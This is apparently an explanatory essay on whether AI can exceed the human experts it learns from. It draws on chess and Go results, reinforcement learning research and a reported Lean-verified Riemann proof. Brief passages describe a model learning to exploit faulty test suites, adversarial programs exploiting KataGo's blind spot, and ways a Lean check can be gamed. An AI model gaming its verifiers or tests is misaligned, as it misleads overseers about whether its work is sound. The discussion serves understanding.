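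At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model with the lowest cap, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits a picture of weak play in which people usually choose reasonable moves but sometimes make a blunder that most of their peers would have avoided.

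The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not diverse enough, because they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Three models are too few to confirm this, though the theory predicts it.

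The experiment compared the models with individual players and did not include a vote by the players. But the models could not just count moves, because after about 15 moves most positions appear only once in the records. A model has to estimate what many players would have done there.

In *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell sees AI as a new way to organise and coordinate human intelligence. He thinks the chess models extract knowledge from a group that is collectively more capable than any of its members, which is a reason to doubt that such models are on the way to AGI. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Farrell's reading fits this experiment well, but the experiment examined only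 one way for a model to outperform its teachers, so it can't show that there are no others.

### Combining what different people know

Real experts don't all write about the same things. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a legal question mostly imitates lawyers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this skill selection. It distinguishes skill selection from skill denoising, in which errors average out, and from skill generalisation, in which a model combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

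The researchers tested all three with a made-up world of people, places and facts, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They had simulated experts write paragraphs about this world, then trained language models on those paragraphs.

In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still became almost perfect, and it did better the more the experts kept to subjects they knew. A proof for two experts gives the general condition, which is that each expert has to write more often about the questions they answer better than the other expert does.

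That condition often holds, but *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives astrology as an exception, because the people who write the most about it do not have the most accurate beliefs about it.

Generalisation was harder for the models. Suppose one expert knows which town a writer comes from and another knows which country the town is in, so neither can name the writer's country alone. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on separate facts like these, along with 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both steps. On new questions that needed facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Rewording the facts in various ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it was right more than 60% of the time.

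The model answered some questions that no individual expert could. But two experts who shared what they knew could have answered nearly all of them, so the model did much worse on this test than the experts could have done together. The model was small, with about a billion adjustable numbers. In practice, a model may still have an advantage, because experts have to know whom to ask. In a group of a thousand, most pairs of people will never meet, but a model can train on what all of them wrote.

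Cunningham, an economist, describes five mechanisms by which an imitator could beat the people it imitates. Three of them, which he calls noise, specialisation and interpolation, correspond to the three in the taxonomy. His example of interpolation is algebraic. In a numerical version, a machine has a dial and three switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the reading when it is up and subtracts the same amount when it is down. Anna and Ben have both seen the dial at 8 with every switch up. Anna has also seen it at 4 with only the second switch down, and Ben has seen it at 6 with only the third down. Neither can work out the reading with only the second and third switches down. Anyone with both records can work out that it is 2, because turning the second switch down lowers the reading by 4 and turning the third down lowers it by 2.

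Cunningham's other two mechanisms don't have counterparts in the taxonomy. He calls one priors, meaning assumptions about which patterns are likely. Astronomers might record a planet's position for centuries without noticing a cycle. A model that learned to predict the records could pick up the cycle because its assumptions differ from theirs. He adds that the wording of a prompt would then matter. If asked directly where Venus will be in June, the model might answer from the astronomers' mistaken theory, but it might predict the position better if given the opening words of an observation record.

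This mechanism exposes a weakness in the imitation argument. Human text contains records of what happened as well as people's opinions. A scientific paper, for example, describes an experiment and then reports its result. To predict that result from the description, a model would have to do something the scientists may have been unable to do, since they had to run the experiment to find out. Perfect prediction of human text is therefore a much higher standard than human ability. Whether training gets models far towards this standard is a separate question. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of better priors. The nearest evidence he gave was research since the 1950s, which has found that simple statistical formulas often outdo experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information.

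The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot explain. Most people can tell whether a joke is funny, but few can write a good one on demand. A model that learns to predict people's judgements of jokes has in effect learned what they find funny, and a computer can then search for jokes that the model rates highly. The jokes it finds might be funnier than any those people could write.

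Cunningham also sets out four standards for calling a machine superhuman. Its error could be lower than that of the average person, the group's average answer, the best person, or whichever person is best at each particular question. He thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise. A machine could meet the last only through interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. Beating the human pool is at least as hard as meeting that last standard, because the pool's members can also work together. Anna and Ben could have solved the dial problem by talking, so interpolation alone doesn't take a machine beyond a perfectly organised pool.

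### Learning from results instead of examples

Reinforcement learning removes the human target from training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the version that developers use for mathematics and programming, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which also does without human feedback on each answer. A common form works like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at a solution.
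2. A verifier marks each attempt, usually with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
3. The training program compares each mark with the average mark for that group of attempts.
4. It makes the choices in the above-average attempts more probable and those in the below-average attempts less probable.
5. The updated model attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. If attempt i has mark rᵢ, and the group's marks have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

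Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. This calculation does not depend on how often people write either answer.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier can correct a mistake that most experts share. If 60% of experts make the same mistake and the rest are right, a model that imitates them starts out right 40% of the time, and sampling at a lower temperature makes it right less often. If the verifier recognises the right answer, reinforcement learning rewards that answer and penalises the common mistake. After enough rounds, the model can be right nearly all the time.

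People may still be involved in less obvious ways. In mathematics, the verifier often compares the model's final answer with one that a person supplied. The model may find its own method, but it trains only on problems that someone has already solved. Other verifiers don't need a known answer. They can test whether a program works or check every step of a formal proof, even if no one has written such a program or proof before.

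In games, self-play removes the need for a stock of problems. A program plays against a copy of itself, the rules determine who won, and training makes the winner's moves more probable. The improved program then plays a copy of itself. Because its opponent is always about as strong as it is, the program always has something to learn from the next game. Cunningham points out that this is not imitation, because the program observes directly whether it has won. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned this way without any human games.

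In a game such as Go, self-play gives the program a useful signal from the first game, because one player wins even when both are beginners. Most other problems don't offer this. In mathematics, for example, every attempt at a hard problem can fail. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, if all the marks in a group are 0, their mean is also 0, and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, so the model will usually learn nothing from the problem, even though the hardest problems could teach it the most.

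The method also depends on how much time and computation each check takes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) contrasts mathematics and programming, where checking takes little of either, with research on language models, where testing one proposal can mean training a whole model. It uses a second model to predict how much each proposal would help, and occasional real experiments to keep the predictions accurate. A new drug or an economic policy can take years to test. Reinforcement learning could in principle go beyond human ability in those fields too, but it may have far fewer attempts to learn from.

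The verifier matters so much because training rewards whatever it accepts and, without human examples to copy, nothing else in the process distinguishes better work from worse. If a set of tests passes some faulty programs, the model can learn to write that kind of faulty program.

### When people are the judges

For many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, no program can check the answer. For these tasks, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers. Cunningham notes that a second model usually learns to predict these ratings, and the first model trains on its predictions.

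The target is then what people prefer, which can be better than what they produce, because checking is often easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a judge who could never have written a particular essay may still recognise that it is better than another. If judges can do this reliably, training can make a model produce better work than they could produce themselves.

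Cunningham describes an early example in which a team at OpenAI used people's ratings of summaries to train a model to summarise texts. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham warns that the comparison may have been unfair, because the raters had explicit criteria and the people who wrote the human summaries may not have been trying to meet them.

Judges stop being useful once they can't tell good work from better work. If two proofs look equally convincing to every judge but only one is correct, the judges' ratings can't teach a model to prefer the correct one. Shared errors can make this worse, because if 60% of judges prefer an answer that sounds confident but is wrong, training rewards that answer. A model trained on their ratings is therefore limited by the human judges' ability to recognise good work, which can be well above their ability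 to produce it.

The gap between the ability to judge work and the ability to produce it depends on the task. It is wide for a puzzle with a short solution that anyone can check. It is much narrower for a ten-year business plan, because judging the plan well takes much the same understanding as writing it. Judges can evaluate harder work by dividing a long argument into steps, running tests or waiting for the outcome. An engineer who can't follow the design of a new engine can still measure how much fuel it uses. The model then gets past the judges because a measurement has replaced human opinion.

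Models can also learn to check their own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge whether solutions were correct also made it better at solving problems. The training still relied on an outside verifier to determine which solutions were correct. A model that learned only from its own judgement could become more confident in its mistakes.

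On some tasks, human judgement defines the right answer. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly whatever people take it to mean. A machine can predict that more consistently than any one person can, but it can't be right when everyone else is wrong, so the ceiling claim is true of such tasks by definition. Cunningham also points out that many tests of AI treat human answers as correct even where people could be mistaken, for example about whether a blurred photograph shows a dog. On such a test, a machine that gave the right answer where people were mistaken would be marked wrong.

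### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In games, reinforcement learning can build a skill from nothing. Language models already have many abilities before this training begins, and researchers disagree about whether it gives them new ones or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, a language model might never get far beyond what it learned by imitation.

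Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A high score at k = 1 means the model is reliable, while a high score at k = 256 means it can reach the answer, even if it rarely does.

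Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through this reinforcement learning. The versions with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion adjustable numbers led its counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

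An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solves only A.

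Lucky guesses could also have produced these results, since a model with many attempts may reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. In one set of school mathematics questions, the base model had correctly answered 25 very hard ones, and for 24 of these at least one solution used sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to succeed because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

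They also tested distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation raised a small model's score at every number of attempts they tested. Imitating a good teacher therefore expanded what the model could do, which reinforcement learning had not done. But the result doesn't explain where the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, got its own ability. DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model that had itself gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

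Others have since replicated this pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, reinforcement learning raised the score on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, while the score at 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Cai and colleagues agree that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to stay within the base model's range. In their experiments it lowered the average score at 256 attempts by half a point. To address the problem of attempts that all fail, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems just within or just beyond a model's reach. They then gave the model worked solutions to about 20 of these and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average score at 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this doesn't show that reinforcement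 learning can expand a model's abilities on its own, but it does suggest that a little outside help can help a lot. Cai and colleagues also mention more optimistic studies, which ran reinforcement learning for longer or judged the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact changes by which reinforcement learning improves a model. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success on single attempts from 10% to 19.3%. They then had the base model, the version before this training, write its own solutions, but substituted the improved model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making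 the base model begin with "Alright", as the improved model always did, recovered 35%.

These results suggest that the base model already had most of what it needed and went wrong at a few important points. But reinforcement learning did more than amplify the base model's existing preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried a method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability, and on these problems it did no better than taking the most likely token each time. The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that a model doesn't have to lose so much variety to become more reliable.

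Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. That chance falls to 23% if the success rate is 0.1%, and to practically zero if it is one in a million. If reinforcement learning made such a rare success reliable, the model would appear to have gained a new ability on a test that allows 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. At that extreme, every model could produce every answer, so the important question is how often it produces a correct one.

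The dispute also leaves open whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. Both sides' experiments compare a model with its earlier self, on competition problems that have known human solutions. A base model's limit is the hardest problem it can occasionally solve, which needn't be the hardest problem people can solve. If a base model wrote a valid proof of an unsolved theorem once in 200 attempts, a proof checker could pick it out without any further training.

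It is also unclear how far the findings extend to the most capable systems. The experiments mostly used small, freely available models and much less training than leading developers can afford. Yue and colleagues did not test whether far more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. They suggest that current methods may explore too little of the vast range of possible texts, and that models may need longer interactions with an environment to gain new experience. They contrast their results with those in games such as Go, where reinforcement learning has found new strategies and surpassed human players.

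## What happened in games, where machines met the best human players and teams?

In Go and chess, the rules decide who wins, so a machine can be compared with the best humans without anyone judging the quality of its work. People have also pooled their knowledge of these games for centuries, through teachers, books and published records of play. If this pooled knowledge were a ceiling, programs would have caught up with the best players and then stopped improving.

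### AlphaGo against one player, then five

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. To build AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it through reinforcement learning. The program also examined many ways the game could continue before each move.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. The program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022). Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, after which AlphaGo played several bad moves.

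A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals around New Year 2017. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

On 26 May, the day before Ke Jie's last game, AlphaGo played a team of five professionals: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. DeepMind had announced the game as a test of how AlphaGo would adapt to the players' "combined style". The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) reports that they could talk throughout and try out variations on their own board. The team resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* calls all five players world champions and concludes that combining them created no chances against AlphaGo.

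This was only one game, and a team as strong as AlphaGo would still have had a 50% chance of losing it. The game was also relaxed. Google (2017) wrote that winning or losing "took the backseat" that day, and quoted Chen as saying that the format required a lot of coordination in what is usually an individual game. The five players also shared one clock, so time spent discussing one move left less for later moves.

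Earlier results make it unlikely that the team was that good. Elo ratings, which both Go and chess use, turn the difference between two players into an expected score. Against an opponent rated d points higher, a player should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. If the professionals who played Master online had each had a 5% chance of winning, they would have lost all 60 games less than 5% of the time. Their real chance was therefore probably lower, which corresponds to a gap of more than 500 points. Consulting one another would have had to close that whole gap to make the team AlphaGo's equal. The online games were fast, which may have hurt the humans more than the program, but Ke Jie also lost all three of his slow games.

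A much larger team with weeks for each move might have done better than five people playing together for an afternoon. But Go players also pool their knowledge in a slower way, by studying and building on one another's games.

### Learning Go without human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go and let it learn by playing against itself, starting with random moves.

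The first version trained for three days and played 4.9 million games, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the match against Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat Master 89–11.

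| Program | Used human games in training? | Rating | Record against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Won 60 online games, then beat Ke Jie 3–0 and the team of five, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 | No public match |

AlphaGo Zero played no public match because DeepMind had already retired AlphaGo from competition after the Wuzhen event (Hassabis and Silver, 2017, *AlphaGo's next move*). The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman is that it beats programs that beat the best humans.

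The program that won 100–0 also had a better network, so the score doesn't measure how much it gained by not using human games. Silver and colleagues estimate that two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 rating points each. For a fairer comparison, they trained an identical network to imitate expert moves from an online Go server. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

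In a commentary on the research, the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that systems using reinforcement learning can "perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports. The comparison supports him for Go, where imitation alone held a program back. But human examples didn't set a permanent limit, since AlphaGo Lee and Master both began by imitating people and beat the best human players after reinforcement learning.

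Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead. When it played the move its network ranked highest without looking ahead, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move in 0.4 seconds. A human team can divide up the analysis of a position, but it can't work nearly that fast.

### How close had human players come to the best play?

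After losing to Master, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). No one knows what perfect Go looks like, so no one can measure how far human play falls short of it. But a superhuman program can give a rough idea of how much better people could have played.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo, a strong Go program, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human moves stayed almost flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs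 the following year.

The line was probably flat because the professionals shared mistakes that no one in the community could see. The later rise shows that they had not reached the limit of the game or of human ability, since the same kind of players improved within a few years.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They found a similar improvement when they looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves after the 20th also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data.

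A natural experiment suggests that the new programs, rather than some other change in 2016, made Go players better. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. They also cite an estimate that average move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off.

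This evidence is limited because KataGo learned in much the same way as the programs that professionals now study. If those programs share a mistake and people copy it, KataGo may count the copied mistake as an improvement. Shin and colleagues also looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, so their results don't cover most of the middle game or the endgame.

People had still learned a lot about Go from centuries of shared study. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. Brinkmann and colleagues report that human moves have increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero over the past 300 years. During training, AlphaGo Zero found several corner sequences that professionals already used, although it later favoured variants that were new to them.

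In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The first two moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and the main families of openings stayed the same. Beheim concludes that people and self-taught programs had converged on similar openings, which he sees as a success for collective problem-solving. His evidence is indirect because he left out all games involving programs, but it suggests that Ke Jie was too harsh.

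Handicap games give another rough measure of the gap. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even contest shows how far apart the players are. Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones in January 2018 and won. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won one of the two games with a two-stone handicap and lost the game without a handicap. DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but it based that figure on games between the programs and warned that it did not apply to games against people.

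These few games suggest a gap of about two stones between leading professionals and the programs of 2018 and 2019. Perfect play could be stronger still, so this gap is a minimum for how far play can exceed the human level. Handicap games may also understate the gap, because a program trained mostly on even games can play poorly from a position it rates as nearly lost.

Players only two stones weaker than a program can lose almost every game, because a Go game contains many decisions and small losses add up. If a professional lost an average of a fifth of a point to a program on each of 100 turns, with a random variation of one point (standard deviation) per turn, the average loss over the game would be 20 points, roughly the value of a two-stone handicap. The standard deviation over the game would be only 10 points, so the professional would win about 2% of games. A human community can therefore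 be close to a machine on each decision and still lose nearly every time.

### Chess with and without a human partner

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Engineers and grandmasters had largely designed how it evaluated positions, and it could examine about 200 million positions a second. A machine that relied heavily on human expertise could therefore outplay any of the experts behind it, because it applied their knowledge to far more positions than they could.

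The gap has since become very wide. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had a rating of 2,845 in February 2019, while the chess program Stockfish 9 had 3,438, according to *The main tasks of a semiotics of artificial intelligence*. With that 593-point gap, Carlsen would be expected to score about 3 points in 100 games, for example from six draws and no wins. This estimate is approximate because people and chess programs earn their ratings against different opponents. Stockfish's developers have released many stronger versions since then, and no human has ever reached 2,900.

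After his defeat, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine. People often call these human-engine teams centaurs. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of humans and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed this to the amateurs' skill at directing the machines. In a similar event in 2014, centaurs won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42, though these totals mean little without knowing how many of each took part.

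Those tournaments are the main support for the popular idea that a human and a machine together play better chess than a machine alone, but they are old, and engines have since become much stronger. More recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where the international federation allows players to use engines and gives them days to think about a move. Nearly all games in recent finals of its world championship have ended in draws.

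The draws could mean that the human partners no longer add anything, or that there is little left to add, since most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw. Tournaments between engines would also produce too many draws, so organisers often start games from positions that favour one side. The best engines may therefore have little room left to improve their results in chess, but they already play far better than any human.

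A better test would be a long match between an engine alone and the same engine with an expert adviser, using equal hardware and unbalanced starting positions. The adviser would need to know when the engine was wrong. Engines have traditionally misjudged some blocked positions, in which one side is ahead but cannot break through, so a human may still be useful there. With only a few minutes per move, an adviser who overruled the engine would probably make its play worse.

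The match at Wuzhen that paired people with AlphaGo didn't settle the matter for Go either, because both sides included a human. Gu Li and Lian Xiao, both leading professionals, each alternated moves with their own copy of the program. At one point, Gu Li's copy proposed resigning. He refused, and his side resigned 22 moves later.

Human experts would become stronger as a group if they could learn from the programs. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee as an example of machine knowledge that humans lack. The researchers looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and taught some of them to four top grandmasters, who became better at solving positions that used those ideas. So people can learn at least some of the ideas found by machines, even if no person had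 discovered them first.

### Amateurs who can beat superhuman programs

Superhuman Go programs can also lose in ways that a good human player would not. In 2022 and 2023, a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to judge human moves. One of these attackers won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any professional, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

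The attacker won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it can't be saved, and a capture that large usually decides the game. Many human players would see the danger in time.

Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur on the team, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback* reports that he also used it to beat Leela Zero, another leading program. Training KataGo on examples of the attack made it more resistant, but in later experiments new attackers still beat the improved versions in most games.

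The weakness probably persisted because the programs train by self-play, against copies that misjudge the same positions and so rarely exploit the mistake. Professional Go players had the same problem before 2016, and in both cases an outsider with different habits exposed the errors.

These defeats complicate the claim that machines have passed the human pool in Go. A pool that includes Pelrine can beat KataGo, so KataGo does not reliably outperform it, and the standard Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence requires reliability, among other things. But people found this strategy with the help of another machine, which had access to KataGo's network and played a huge number of games against it. A pool limited to the tools of 2010 would not have had that help.

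KataGo is worse than a good amateur at judging one unusual type of position, but this weakness is not evidence of a ceiling either. A ceiling would also have limited its strength in ordinary Go, where it is far better than any human. This uneven ability is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by "strange intelligence."

### Why games are easier than other problems

DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaGo Zero no human games, but they did give it the rules of Go, so it could compute every legal move, the exact position that would follow and the score of a finished game. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. Doctors and economic planners have no comparable simulator, and people may disagree about the right measure of success.

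Practice was also very fast. If each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games had been a one-day laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still have needed 13 years. Slow experiments might keep a machine near the human level for a long time, but they also slow human experts down.

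## Have machines solved problems that whole research communities had not?

Research has no rules that decide who wins, so it is harder than in Go or chess to tell when a machine has outdone people. Open problems offer one test. If a machine solves a problem that specialists have not solved despite decades of work, it has done something that human experts together had not yet managed.

Mathematics has the clearest examples, because mathematicians agree in advance on many of the important open problems and can usually settle whether a proof is correct.

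### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at every negative even number, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

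The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, explains. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate for the primes up to x is always less than

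√x · ln(x) / 8π

once x reaches 2,657. For one million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Riemann hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with an unreleased version of the company's AI model, Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

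*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from the note, which describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. They built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones. If you can build one that vanishes m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m. With d = 1,000 and m = 50, there are at most 20 such points. But detecting repeated zeros takes calculus, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of calculus.

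Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might work. This led him and Claude to a chain of transformations called theta lifts, in which each link does the job of one repeated zero. Claude then suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand links when X is one million. Alpöge writes that Claude made tens of contributions like this and "far outpaced me" near the end. In a footnote he concedes that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

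Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this account. Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He also works for the company that sells Claude, and he made the announcement the day after it went public. These are reasons for caution about who did what, but anyone can check the proof itself.

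Few people had expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had predicted one around 2035. In October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050.

### What a proof checker can establish

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from a few basic assumptions (axioms). An AI model's wrong attempts don't matter, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

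noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel does not settle:

- The author may have added axioms, and so assumed something that needed proof.
- The author may have left a gap. Lean lets people mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and it then accepts everything built on that step.
- The formal statement may not be the famous problem. Suppose someone sets out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "two whole numbers" by mistake. Lean will accept a proof of the easy statement, and a person has to notice the difference.

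The last danger was smaller than usual here, because mathematicians had written the formal statement before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version. ENTER.CO reports that his five main theorems depend only on three standard axioms. This rules out unfinished steps, since Lean lists any use of "sorry" as an extra axiom.

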